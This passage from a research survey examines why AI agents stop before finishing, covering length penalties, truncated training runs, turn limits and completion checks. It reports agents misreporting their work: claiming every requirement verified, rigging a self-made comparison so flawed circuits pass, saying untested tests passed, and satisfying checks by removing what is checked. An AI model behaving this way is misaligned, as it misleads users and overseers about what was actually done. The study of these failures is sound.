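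The two designs create different reasons to stop. Under the Kimi formula, there is always some reward for a shorter answer. Under the other design, the library's agent would have no reason to skip its last two requirements until it got near the limit, when it would have a strong reason to. Cognition saw similar behavior in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it called "context anxiety". This is a reason to suspect such a penalty but doesn't confirm it, because Anthropic hasn't published how it scored long attempts.

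### Charging agents for tokens, turns and tool calls

Penalties for agents have more to count. Cursor combines thinking tokens, the tokens in tool calls and their results, the final message, and the numbers of calls and turns into one measure of effort, *x*. It then charges:

C(*x*) = ((1 + *kx*)^(1 − *s*) − 1) ÷ (*k*(1 − *s*))

The settings *k* and *s* control how quickly the curve flattens. With *k* = 1 and *s* = 0.5, for example, the first three units of effort add 2 to the penalty, the next five add another 2, and the next seven add 2 more. An extra step therefore adds much more to the penalty on a quick request than at the end of a long job, which should weaken the incentive to abandon a long job near the end.

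Kim and colleagues use a logarithmic penalty, which has a similar effect. A successful run of *n* tokens gets a reward of 1 if it stays within an allowance *N*, and 1 − α ln(*n*/*N*) if it goes over. If α is 0.1 and the run is already past its allowance, going from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.07, while going from 160,000 to 200,000 lowers it by only 0.02. Failed runs get zero whatever their length, so failing quickly brings no advantage.

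Other methods avoid penalising necessary work. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) sets a threshold of *B* tool calls for each task and applies a penalty of α × (calls − *B*) ÷ *B* only when an agent exceeds it. A separate part of the reward covers missing steps. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) penalises coding agents for any turn longer than 2,048 tokens, except the last, so an agent can avoid the penalty by writing shorter turns without taking fewer turns.

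Ye and colleagues point out that subtracting a cost from the reward can rank a failure above a success. At 0.1 per tool call, an agent that succeeds after 12 calls earns −0.2, while one that fails without making any earns 0. They multiply instead:

reward = value of the result × [1 + 0.5 tanh(γ(1 − *u*))]

The term *u* is the number of calls divided by the task's budget, plus the share of the required evidence that the agent never found. Repeated calls count twice, and γ sets how steeply the reward falls as *u* rises. The factor in brackets stays between 0.5 and 1.5. A success has a value of 1, so its reward is at least 0.5, and partial credit for a failure is always lower than that.

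This ordering depends on the grader detecting failures. If the library's agent skips two requirements and the grader accepts the result, both this formula and the one for FrogNano count the run as a success. The evidence term helps a little, because it penalises the agent for what it never looked up even when the grader accepts the answer.

Widely used models have also been trained with such penalties. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, report that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was trained with a linear penalty that starts with the first action, and Kimi K3 with a step penalty. In the version of the step penalty they tested, any run over budget earns −1 even if it succeeds. An agent that can't finish within its budget therefore scores higher by failing within it than by going over, however good the grader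 is.

### What happened to length and accuracy

The strongest evidence that length can fall without a loss in performance comes from Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Its training method, Toggle, alternates between a phase with a token budget for each problem and a phase without one. In the budgeted phase, a correct answer that exceeds the budget earns no reward, but only if the model already solves that problem often enough. The developers set the budgets at the start of training, from the lengths of the model's own correct answers.

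*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) shows the opposite result with a penalty that always applied. The model's task was to judge code, and one measure was its success at "hacks", the programming-contest term for inputs that make somebody's program fail.

| Training | Length or tool use | Success |
|---|---|---|
| *Kimi K2.5*, Toggle | 25% to 30% fewer tokens | Negligible loss |
| Kim and colleagues, logarithmic penalty | Less growth in tokens | No noticeable loss |
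| Ye and colleagues, GAIA | Fewer calls in all six comparisons | Higher in five, equal in one |
| Ye and colleagues, other search questions, mid-sized model | Fewer calls | Lower |
| *Beyond the Verdict*, constant penalty | 17,200 to 12,900 tokens, 10 to 7 turns | 62.3% to 59.1% |

Kim and colleagues made the most direct comparison by training with and without the penalty, but they give no figure for the difference in performance. Ye and colleagues compare their agents with the models before training, so the extra training may explain some of the higher scores. On the other search questions, their smallest and largest models kept or improved their success rates with fewer calls. Size alone doesn't easily explain the drop in success rate at the middle size.

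*Beyond the Verdict* got better results when it restricted the penalty to unusually long, high-scoring attempts on tasks where at least a quarter of the attempts shared the top score. This exempted rare successes on difficult tasks, however long they took. Answers became shorter, fewer attempts timed out, and the average reward didn't show the late decline that appeared without any penalty.

Results can improve when a length penalty is added. In *DAPO*, adding the soft overlong punishment raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 38 to 41. But *VL Norm* (2025) tested the same punishment on a number puzzle with a smaller model and found that it produced the shortest answers and limited performance. *DAPO* allowed answers of more than 16,000 tokens before applying any penalty, and a penalty that starts closer to the length a task needs is more likely to do harm.

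Models seem to lose accuracy on difficult mathematics when their answers are very short. The short version of Kimi k1.5 scored 60.8 on AIME 2024 with an average of 3,272 tokens, while the long version scored 77.5. The two versions were trained differently, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the length penalty.

Lamb and colleagues compared eleven rewards, including one with no penalty for using the budget, under the same training procedure. Their agents worked in a simulated set of apps and in a grid world, and the prompt told them how much of their budget was left. For each budget, they measured the gap between each reward and the best one in the share of tasks completed within budget. The average gap was 3.3 percentage points when a run over budget received 0, and 6.0 points when it received −1. They suggest that the harsher rule may have made agents hesitant near the limit. A linear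 penalty from the first action, the closest match to the library calculation, had an average gap of 3.8 points, so it didn't generally make agents give up.

They also tried cutting off training runs at the budget, which did 7.6 points worse than letting them continue and giving them 0. A run that continues still gives the model something to learn from, including which actions wasted its budget.

### Rewards that made agents do too little

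When Ye and colleagues trained a large model with a conventional reward for efficiency, it drifted partway through training towards making no tool calls. Once every attempt in a group makes the same number of calls, they all receive the same penalty, so the penalty can't steer the model back to using tools. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) similarly warns that strong penalties early in training may teach a model to avoid tools before it has learned when they help. One remedy, in *Translate-R1* (2026), is to penalize the use of a translation tool only after the model has answered correctly several times without it.

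*ASTRA* (2026) varied only the reward and measured how many turns the agents took. When the reward was the share of sub-tasks solved, the number of turns rose rapidly until training collapsed. When it was the number of sub-tasks solved per tool call, turns dropped sharply. Combining the two in an F1 score kept the number of turns stable.

A reward per call is risky because it can favor stopping early. Suppose an agent has solved eight of ten sub-tasks with eight calls, and the last two need three calls each. Its score per call is 1 if it stops and 10/14, or 0.71, if it finishes. The combined reward reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. It equals twice the number of solved sub-tasks, divided by the sum of the total number of sub-tasks and the number of calls. Stopping scores 16/18, or 0.89, and finishing scores 20/24, or 0.83. Finishing would score higher only if the last two sub-tasks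 took four calls or fewer in total. A stable number of turns during training therefore doesn't guarantee that agents finish the sub-tasks that need more calls.

*SearchArt* (2026) uses an efficiency reward intended to prevent runs that are too short or too long. The reward rises as a search agent approaches a minimum number of turns, then stays flat over a range.

### Shorter reasoning and missing work

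An agent can use fewer tokens or turns and still do everything the user asked. After budget training, some of the agents that Lamb and colleagues tested made about 1.9 requests to apps per turn when they had ten turns, while an agent trained only on success made about one. Cursor also found that its penalty led the model to make several tool calls at once. Much of what Toggle removed was repeated verification and mechanical calculation. That is probably harmless in a mathematics problem with one answer, but a second check sometimes shows an agent that it has skipped a requirement.

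The effect of a length penalty also depends on what it counts. A penalty on reasoning alone discourages long reasoning but not long code. The penalty for FrogNano counts reasoning, messages and tool calls, so writing ten functions incurs a larger penalty than writing seven. Cursor's measure also includes the results of tool calls, so reading a long file increases the penalty too. Agents skipped files in OverclaimBench, and it would be reasonable to suspect such a penalty, but the benchmark doesn't show how their developers trained them.

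Few studies measure unfinished work directly. Kim and colleagues classified FrogNano's failures on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents repair bugs in real Python projects. About 7% were premature terminations, while 90.8% came from gaps in the model's reasoning. In the rare failures after step 80, the agent had usually acknowledged that its repair was incomplete and submitted it anyway, often because it considered the task too hard. It seems to have chosen to stop in these cases, and the length penalty used in its training may have contributed. But the researchers didn't publish the same analysis for an agent trained without the penalty, which might have given up just as often.

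The studies that found little or no loss also relied mostly on tasks with good automatic checks, such as mathematics problems with known answers and code with tests. Such checks put *q* close to 1 in the library calculation, so the model should finish unless the remaining work would incur a very large length penalty. These results are good evidence that a penalty can remove needless reasoning, but much weaker evidence about loosely specified projects like Greenblatt's, where a grader may reward a convincing summary.

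A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same tasks with the same imperfect grader, and penalize only one of them for length. A stricter check not used in training would then count the requirements each copy left unmet. Repeating this with graders that overlook more or fewer gaps would show whether early stops appear roughly where the calculation predicts. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

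### What laboratories have acknowledged

No AI lab appears to have confirmed that a length penalty made a deployed model stop before finishing its work. OpenAI never explained GPT-4 Turbo's laziness, and Anthropic attributed the Claude Code complaints to product changes, including an instruction to be brief, rather than to training. Any link between either case and a length penalty is an inference from how such penalties work.

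The closest evidence comes from Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5*, which reports that models trained under rigid token budgets often couldn't make use of more tokens when they later had them, and fell back on "truncated reasoning patterns". Moonshot calls this length-overfitting and designed a training method called Toggle to avoid it. The finding confirms that models can keep their reasoning short even after the budget is lifted, but it concerns reasoning that ends too soon, not agents that leave parts of a job undone.

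Cursor describes unfinished work in a model that it trained with a length penalty. It separately penalises behaviours such as creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. It doesn't say how often this happened or whether the length penalty had encouraged it.

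## Short training examples and short episodes

A model can learn to stop early even if its training never penalises length. If all the answers and runs it learned from were short, it has had little practice with longer ones. In supervised fine-tuning, developers may show the model only short examples. In reinforcement learning, they may end every episode after a fixed number of turns or tokens, so longer attempts cannot earn a reward.

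### The 2,000-word ceiling

In 2024, many models could read a book-length text but didn't write more than a few pages. *LongWriter* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) asked eight models for texts of 1,000 to 30,000 words, such as an article on the history of the Roman Empire. The answers levelled off at about 2,000 words, although none reached the output limit the researchers had set. Requests for more than 10,000 words got shorter answers on average, because models refused more often.

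The researchers suspected that the fine-tuning data was the cause. They took 180,000 chat examples, removed those with answers over a certain length, and fine-tuned the same base model on the rest.

| Longest answer in the training data | Share of examples kept | Longest answers the model then wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | About 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | About 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | About 1,800 words |

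Raising the cap from 1,000 to 2,000 words doubled the length the model could reach but added only about 3,400 examples, so the amount of training data can hardly explain the increase. Pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, had also included much longer texts, but these evidently didn't determine how long the model's answers were.

Bai and colleagues then used GPT-4o to produce long examples. Their software prompted it to plan a text with a word count for each paragraph, then to write one paragraph at a time. GPT-4o reached about 20,000 words this way, up from about 2,000, so it could write long texts when software controlled where it stopped. The researchers added 6,000 of these texts to the fine-tuning data, and the resulting models wrote 10,000 to 20,000 words in a single answer. On requests for 4,000 words or more, the score for matching the requested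 length rose from 0 to 80 out of 100. Answers to short requests didn't become padded.

Long examples didn't always help, though. When the researchers instead took 6,000 long texts from pretraining data and had a model invent an instruction for each, the score on the longest requests stayed at 0. They attribute this to messy texts and instructions unlike those of real users. A model therefore seems to learn how long an answer to a particular kind of request should be, and doesn't simply copy the length of its longest example.

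The 2,000-word ceiling no longer holds. In Arize's 2026 test, GPT-5.5 could write reports of at least 4,950 words, though it stopped some early. Longer training examples may have moved the point at which the model stops, but OpenAI hasn't published the lengths of its training examples, so the cause could be something else.

### "Rest unchanged"

Human writing also contains code with parts left out. A programmer answering a question on a forum may post only the five lines that changed and write "rest unchanged" underneath, because the reader already has the rest. A model that learns from many such answers could treat the comment as a normal part of an answer about code. This may be what the user wants in a chat, but if software pastes the answer over the original file, the omitted code is lost.

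The evidence for this explanation is indirect. GPT-4 Turbo left fewer such comments on Aider's benchmark when it wrote diffs, as one would expect if it had learned the habit from informal answers. But the format wasn't the only thing that had changed, and the result can't show whether the habit came from pretraining or from short answers in fine-tuning. Developers could find out by removing answers that skip parts of the code from the fine-tuning data, as Bai and colleagues did with long answers, and counting the placeholders the model still writes.

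### Agents trained on the beginnings of runs

For an agent, a training example can be a whole run, and long runs take a lot of computing time to train on. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, tested the effect of training on only the beginning of each run. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on a stronger model's completed runs, each cut at one of four lengths. They then gave each trained model eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands.

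| Tokens kept from each run | Training time | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 10.2 hours | 78 | 24 |
| 8,192 | 21.7 hours | 97 | 25 |
| 12,288 | 35.4 hours | 111 | 29 |
| 16,384 | 50.8 hours | 110 | 26 |

Dang and colleagues report that training on the shortest examples made agents stop too early, while training on the longest made them continue unnecessarily. Successful runs took 10.8 steps on average after training on 12,288-token examples and 12.7 after training on 16,384-token examples. The researchers point out that short examples omit what tends to happen late in a run, such as recovering from errors and checking results. Cutting runs short probably also distorts what the model learns about finishing. A 15,000-token run loses its finish action when it is cut to 4,096 tokens, so the only finish actions left in the data come from runs that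 ended quickly.

Longer examples also meant more training, which may account for part of the improvement. It can't account for all of it, because the longest examples took the most training and did no better than the second longest. Choosing the examples helped more. Successful attempts rose from 110 to 122 when the researchers trained first on short beginnings and then on the half of the long continuations to which the model already assigned the highest probability.

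### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

If a model tends to give short answers, a test that requires a very long one can make it look less capable than it is. This possibility was central to a dispute in June 2025 over *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle of increasing size. Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that point the models also began to think less, although most were well below their limit of 64,000 tokens. Giving them the algorithm for one of the puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, didn't help. The researchers took these results as a sign that the models' reasoning was fundamentally limited.

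*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) offered another explanation. The models could write a short program that solved the Tower of Hanoi, but they didn't write out the full list of moves. Some answers included a note that the list was shortened "to avoid making this too long". The automatic scoring counted such an answer as a failure, just like a list of wrong moves.

The full lists would have fitted. At the comment's assumed rate of about 10 tokens per move, eight disks (255 moves) need about 2,550 tokens, and twelve disks need only about 41,000. Most models failed before nine disks. If they were shortening their answers to save space, they did so long before they had to, as one would expect of models trained on few answers that long.

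But shortened lists can't explain all of the failures. Shojaee and colleagues also recorded the first wrong move. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. In a river-crossing puzzle, it made only about four valid moves, although one version it failed takes just 11. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, attempting a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 127 moves. It made an illegal move at move 23, which writing more wouldn't have corrected, then continued with invalid moves and declared the puzzle solved at move 63.

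A later paper, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), reports that no answer was cut off under a limit of 30,000 tokens, and concludes that token limits weren't the main problem. That rules out mechanical truncation, but a model that cuts its own list short wouldn't reach the limit either. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) shows that models can get through a very long solution when each prompt gives the previous move and asks only for the next one, so that no single answer has to be long. But with this method the model also doesn't have to keep track of the whole puzzle, so the result doesn't show how many of the original failures came from giving up.

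A fairer score would separate lists that are correct but incomplete from lists that contain a wrong move. Someone who needs all 255 moves can't use either, but a model that stopped early may only need to continue, while one that made a wrong move has to correct its reasoning.

### What a limit on turns rewards

Suppose the town library's agent is trained by reinforcement learning in episodes of at most 20 turns, but the full lending program takes 30 turns to write. If the grader overlooks missing features, an attempt that stops at turn 18 with seven of the ten features may earn a reward, while one that is still working at turn 20 earns nothing, so training favours stopping early. Even with a perfect grader, the agent can't learn to finish this task, because every attempt is cut off before the program is complete.

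On tasks that fit within the 20-turn limit, an agent that stops when the work is done earns the same reward as one that always stops by turn 20. The difference appears only on longer tasks.

The effect of a length limit depends on how developers treat attempts that reach it. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training a mathematics model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, which initially cut off around 40% of its answers. Those answers scored zero, even if they would have been correct when finished. The average score is therefore the share of answers that fit multiplied by their accuracy. If 60% fit and 70% of those are correct, the score is 42%. If the model shortens its answers so that 90% fit, but only 60% of those are correct, the score rises to 54%.

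Something like this happened in the first 100 training steps. The overall score rose, while accuracy among the answers that fit within the length limit fell sharply. Hasty reasoning may be part of the reason, but answers to harder problems tend to be longer, and they would also have lowered that accuracy once they began to fit.

Developers can instead exclude unfinished attempts from training, so that the model isn't penalized for them. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared the two approaches. Excluding unfinished attempts helped at a limit of 8,000 tokens, helped less at 16,000, made almost no difference at 24,000 and hurt at 32,000. Many answers cut off by a tight limit would have been good, but more of those cut off by a generous limit may be answers that were never going to end, which a model needs to learn not to write. *Part I* (2025), another comparison of training techniques, found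 that models wrote longer answers when developers excluded unfinished ones at a limit of 20,000 tokens.

A harness can also let an agent submit what it has when it reaches the turn limit. In tests of the research agents in *Dr.Credit* (2026), an agent that ran out of turns lost its tools but could still write a report from the material it had collected. If training works this way too, the agent has less reason to stop before the limit, but it may learn to submit incomplete reports.

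### Web agents with longer and longer episodes

In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B to carry out tasks on websites with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 steps per episode, then tested it with a limit of 30. In each round of training, the model learned to imitate its own successful attempts. The agent trained with the 5-step limit improved quickly and then got worse. In the test, it often stopped too soon with plenty of steps left. The agent trained with the 20-step limit learned more slowly, and at first it picked up habits such as trying random links.

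This is good evidence that short episodes can teach an agent to stop early, but the five-step limit also changed what the agent learned from. Tasks typically took around six steps, so the agent had far fewer successes to learn from, and all of them were short. Because training it to imitate those successes is a form of fine-tuning on examples, the agent was also fine-tuned on short examples.

The model sometimes stopped too soon even before this training. Asking it to think again when it declared a task complete raised its success rate from about 24% to at least 28%.

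Shen and colleagues then tried raising the step limit from 10 to 30 during training and compared this with fixed limits on two larger sets of web tasks.

| Training | WebVoyager, tasks completed | WebArena, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Fixed limit of 10 steps | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Fixed limit of 30 steps | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Limit rising from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

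With a fixed limit of 10 steps, the agent took fewer and fewer steps as training went on. With a fixed limit of 30, it soon began to wander and did worse than the untrained model on WebVoyager. With the rising limit, its runs got shorter at first, then longer once the limit had gone up. Longer episodes therefore helped only after the agent had learned to do short tasks well.

### Search agents beyond ten turns

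Training for search agents, which look up answers in a collection of documents or on the web, often allowed ten turns or fewer. *Beyond Ten Turns* (Gao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) raised the limit to 128. During training, its agent's longest runs grew to more than 40 tool calls. The agent's score rose by 9.1 points to 52.8% on the GAIA questions, and by 12 to 13 points on two other tests.

These gains compare the agent before and after all of its training, so they don't isolate the effect of the limit. The training questions were also unusually hard. Accuracy rose when Gao and colleagues forced the trained agent to take more turns, so even after training with room for 128 turns, the agent tended to stop too soon.

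In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a model with four different methods at limits from 4 to 32 searches, and tested each version across the same range. No method gained more than 0.3 points when the test allowed more searches than the training had. Nearly all the questions could be answered within eight searches, so the extra searches were often unnecessary. The result could also mean that agents don't use searches beyond the limit they had in training.

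Allowing more searches during training didn't help either. Three of the four methods did about 5% worse with a limit of 32 searches in both training and testing than with a limit of 4, and the fourth stayed about the same. The reward also affected how often agents searched, whatever the limit. With a maximum of four, agents averaged 3.0 searches under a method that rewarded each useful search, and 1.6 under one that gave more credit to actions near the end of a run.

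The turn limit in training may need to be only somewhat longer than the tasks require. In *SLIC* (2026), small models adjusted electronic circuits over several turns, using feedback from a simulator. Training with a limit of four turns worked about as well as training with eight, while training with one turn did much worse when the test allowed eight. Successful runs typically met the specification after about three turns, so models could practise making corrections within four turns but not within one.

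Habits learned in fine-tuning can also persist through reinforcement learning. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning increased the number of tool calls but couldn't make up for a model that started out making few. Models first fine-tuned on examples with more exploration ended up searching more and scoring higher. Agents trained without any fine-tuning also made relatively few calls, so short examples aren't the only cause of shallow search.

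### Does longer training remove early stopping?

Turn counts alone don't show whether an agent is stopping too early, because they can fall when it works better and rise when it works worse. In *REDSearcher*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that their agent for questions with images used fewer turns after reinforcement learning, which they attribute to a training limit of 20 turns. But its scores rose on eight of nine benchmarks. Their text-only agent's tool calls also fell, from an average of 100.6 to 90.1, while its average score rose from 47.4 to 51.3. Much of the work the agents skipped was probably unnecessary.

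In *T1* (2026), by contrast, the average run grew from 22 to 30 turns because the harness failed to summarise earlier work and agents repeated it. In one run from *OpenResearcher* (2026), an agent used all of its 100 turns but searched only once. It spent most of the other turns announcing searches it never made.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared models' success rates before and after reinforcement learning under different turn limits. The trained models' advantage grew as the limit rose, and under tight limits they sometimes did worse than the original models. Training seems to have improved the agents' use of long runs more than their choice of individual steps.

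Training on longer examples raised the length at which models stopped writing, but didn't remove the limit. Bai and colleagues' models stopped at 10,000 to 20,000 words, and their training data contained fewer than 100 examples of 20,000 words or more. When the researchers asked for the same kind of article at different lengths, the answers levelled off at about the same point, which is fairly good evidence that the model had learned a length and wasn't just finding the task too hard.

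For agents, length and difficulty are harder to separate, because long tasks usually contain harder steps and more chances to go wrong. Greenblatt saw Opus 4.6 get much further than Opus 4.5 before it began to stop early, but the model, the context window and his tasks had all changed. Researchers could train agents with different limits on episode length, then give them lists of small, equally difficult items, such as 40, 400 or 4,000 error codes to explain. If the agents had learned to stop at a particular length, each should stop after about the same amount of work on every list, and those trained on longer episodes should stop later.

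## Trials of completion checks

Most people who use an agent can't change its training, but they can require it to pass a completion check before it stops. A completion check is any test, checklist or reviewer that determines whether the work is done. Without one, the agent judges its own work, and it can be wrong without any deception.

### How an agent passes its own work

The town library's agent might test lending and returns, find that both work, and assume the rest of the program does too. It might check a proxy, such as whether the program starts without an error. Or it might reread its own notes instead of the code, even though the notes list the email reminders as done only because the agent had planned them.

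*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026), a study of models and harnesses, examined 45 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks that the model Kimi K3 had failed in a harness built with openJiuwen, an agent framework. The agent had generally kept track of its progress. Across all 63 tasks attempted, the harness compressed the conversation only once, and that summary preserved the measured scores, the rejected approaches and where to resume.

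The agent lacked a reliable way to verify that it had finished. Of the 45 failed runs, 35 ended with a report, and in all 35 the agent stated that it had verified every requirement. In three of these runs, the agent had noticed something wrong but blamed a cause outside its work, such as a fault in its own test. The grader later failed the work on those same points.

One task was to design the circuits of an 8-bit games console whose video output exactly matched a reference picture. The agent had a test program for the console but not the picture, so it wrote its own software model of the console and compared the model's output with the circuit's. Real repairs cut the mismatch more than a hundredfold, but some of it remained.

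The agent then changed the comparison. It held the circuit's output at frame 40, ran its software model on to frame 60, and found no difference between the two pictures. It took this as proof that the design was exact. When the harness prompted it to re-check the requirements, it spent seven more turns on the same faulty comparison. The grader found 123 of the 61,440 pixels wrong.

In another harness, the same model kept working until it had removed the defect, and it passed every test. The task was therefore within its ability. But Li and colleagues counted only one run per task in each harness, so the different outcome could be due to chance.

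A similar problem is common when agents install research software. In *DeployBench*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave five models 51 tasks that required getting a published paper's code running on a new machine. In 102 of the 181 failed runs, the agent itself decided to stop, often after checking something easier than the task required or something different. For example, software can load without an error and still fail when someone runs the paper's experiment. The instructions may have contributed to these failures, because they asked the agent to run a simple test, while the grader ran an experiment from the paper.

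### Asking the agent to check again

The simplest remedy is to ask the agent whether it has really finished, though an agent that repeats a bad test will get the same wrong answer. The openJiuwen harness prompted Kimi K3 to re-check every requirement on 54 of the 63 tasks. This led to extra testing but didn't decide the outcome in any of the matched runs that Li and colleagues read.

*CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) compared finish rules in a controlled experiment with small models that operate a desktop computer. When the agent declared a task done, the software asked the same model for four more possible next actions. One rule let the agent stop if most of these were also "done", while the other required all of them to be. The table gives the results for OpenCUA-7B on 361 tasks, averaged over repeated runs.

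| Finish rule | Tasks completed | False completions | Runs that reached the step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides alone | 26.1% | 241 | 19 |
| Majority must agree | 27.2% | 232 | 29 |
| All must agree | 30.6% | 172 | 65 |

The strict rule prevented about 70 false completions, but the agent completed only about 16 more tasks. Many of the other runs continued until they reached the 100-step limit. A check can therefore reduce false completions much more than it increases finished work, because some agents can't solve the task even when they are kept from stopping.

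The strict rule was also an unreliable test of completion. In a rough analysis by task, only about 57% of the work it accepted was correct, and it rejected only about 26% of the incorrect work. A check in which the model wrote a critique of its own work did slightly worse on both measures. Adding this written check to another small model, Qwen3-VL-30B, barely changed its success rate, which was 34.2% with the check and 35.3% without it. After a rejection, the model often simply declared the task done again. These results may not apply to larger models, which Lee and Choi think make better use of written criticism.

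### Lists with a mark for each requirement

A written list lets an agent check its work against something other than its own impression. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes a harness in which the first agent turns the user's request into a list of features. Later agents, each starting with an empty context window, build one feature at a time and change its status from failing to passing after testing it.

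The list was meant to stop new agents from declaring a partly built program finished. They did this after seeing how much was already there, according to *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, ericfode's summary of the post. The list shows them which features are still marked as failing. The software company ZenML notes in its own summary that the example list had more than 200 features, all marked as failing at the start. Anthropic stored the list as JSON, a strict data format, because Claude was less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text.

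But the agent still decides when to mark a feature as complete, and Anthropic found that Claude would do so without testing the feature from start to finish. Anthropic gave Claude browser tools so that it could use the program as a person would. Anthropic's post is a practitioner's report and doesn't measure how much the feature list alone increased completion.

The best measured evidence for lists is indirect. Agents completed far more of the patient cases in *BABA-Bench* when they had the full route, but the route also told them how to do the work. The agent or person who writes a list can also leave something out. If the library's agent leaves the monthly report off its list, every item can be marked correctly and the report will still be missing.

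### Tests that must run

A harness can take the decision to stop away from the agent by running a test itself and reading the result. In *NL2Repo-Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better when it could see the tests, but it still decided when to stop.

Claude Code users usually enforce a test with a stop hook like Vanik's, but with a script that runs the tests instead of searching for phrases. If the tests fail, Claude receives the reason as its next instruction. Anthropic's hooks guide also describes hooks that ask a Claude model for a verdict or start an agent to investigate.

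Eric Roby recommends stop hooks in *The Stop Hook That Won't Let Claude Lie to You*. Claude had told him that all tests passed when it hadn't run them all, and he found a failure when he ran them himself. He advises asking narrow questions, such as whether the test command succeeded, because "Is the work complete?" is too vague and often gets the wrong verdict. He adds that a hook can confirm that Claude ran its tests, but not that the tests are good.

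A hook that always blocks would keep the agent running forever. To prevent this, Claude Code passes the script a signal when an earlier block has already sent Claude back to work, and the standard example then lets Claude stop. Roby's script does the same before it reaches the test command, so it doesn't run the tests a second time. Claude could fail the tests, make one bad repair and stop. A safer script would run the tests every time and limit the number of attempts.

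In April 2026, users in the Hacker News discussion *Claude 4.7 is ignoring stop hooks* reported that the newer model ignored instructions from hooks. This may be because Anthropic had trained it to distrust commands in tool results, although other users suspected badly written scripts.

### When the check itself is weak

An agent can pass a check and still leave work undone if the check is too easy to satisfy. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, tested the checks in their own catalogue of agent loops and found 47 that an agent could satisfy by removing what the check was supposed to examine. These checks had already passed review and shipped.

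A completion check might confirm that every error code on a library's help page has an explanation. An empty page would pass, because it has no unexplained codes. The check should first confirm that the page lists all 40 of the library's error codes.

One of the faulty checks was supposed to catch invented legal citations. It built its search pattern from a list of known sources, so it missed citations to any other source, and an invented case from an invented source passed.

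Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired the checks and tested them on 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work, all of which the checks rejected. But they had used the same pieces to find the checks' faults, so the test favored the repaired checks. When they damaged work in new ways, the repaired checks accepted 23.3% of it. This rate applies only to these checks, but it is a good reason to test a check on mistakes its author didn't anticipate.

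Weak checks also do harm in training, because an agent can get more reward by stopping early if the grader overlooks enough of the missing work.

### A reviewer with fresh context

A second agent can judge work that a fixed test can't. It starts without the worker's conversation, so it doesn't inherit the worker's belief that a feature is finished, but it still needs the original request and access to the work. Greenblatt found that reviewers did worse after reading a persuasive report by the worker.

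In March 2026, Anthropic described a harness with a planner, a builder and a separate evaluator that clicked through the running program. Before each stage, the builder and evaluator agreed on what would count as done. One stage had 27 criteria, and the evaluator sent the work back if it fell below any threshold.

The evaluator was lenient at first. It would find a real problem, conclude that it didn't matter, and approve the work. It also tested superficially. The engineer compared its verdicts with his own and rewrote its instructions over several rounds. He found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the builder critical of its own work.

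The engineer tested the harness by having it build a program for making video games. A single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the full harness took six hours and cost $200, according to yx-yan's summary of the post. The game in the single agent's version didn't respond to the controls. In the harness's version, he could move his character and play, despite some rough physics.

This is a demonstration more than a controlled trial. There was one run of each kind, and the planner had expanded the request to 16 features, so much of the extra cost paid for a larger program. The comparison also can't separate the evaluator's contribution from the planner's. The evaluator's individual findings are better evidence about unfinished work. In a later music program, it found a record button that switched on and off but didn't capture sound. The builder hadn't fixed this placeholder by the second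 review.

*Argus* (2026) gives counts for a larger set of tasks. Its system sent 466 of 731 tasks to an independent reviewer, which accepted 388 at the first review, sent 43 back and declared 35 blocked. After revision, 34 of the 43 passed the official tests. The reviewer's feedback fixed at most 34 tasks, since some may have been correct before the revision. The system chose which tasks to review, so comparing reviewed and unreviewed tasks wouldn't show the reviewer's effect.

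A reviewer may no longer be worth using once the builder improves. An Anthropic engineer using Claude Opus 4.6 moved the evaluation to the end of the run and found it unnecessary for work the model could already do reliably, but still helpful for work near the limit of the model's ability.

A reviewer can also work alongside a test. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that if work has to pass both, adding the reviewer can't let more bad work through, though it can cause more false alarms. If either one can approve the work, adding the reviewer can let more bad work through.

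### Restarting until a condition holds

A restart loop keeps sending the agent back to work until some condition is met. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* describes the simplest version, in which a script starts a fresh agent each time and the agent reads the plan and progress from files. The new agent has plenty of room in its context window, so it should be less likely to rush. But it depends on the previous agent's notes, and if they record an unfinished feature as done, the new agent may treat it as done.

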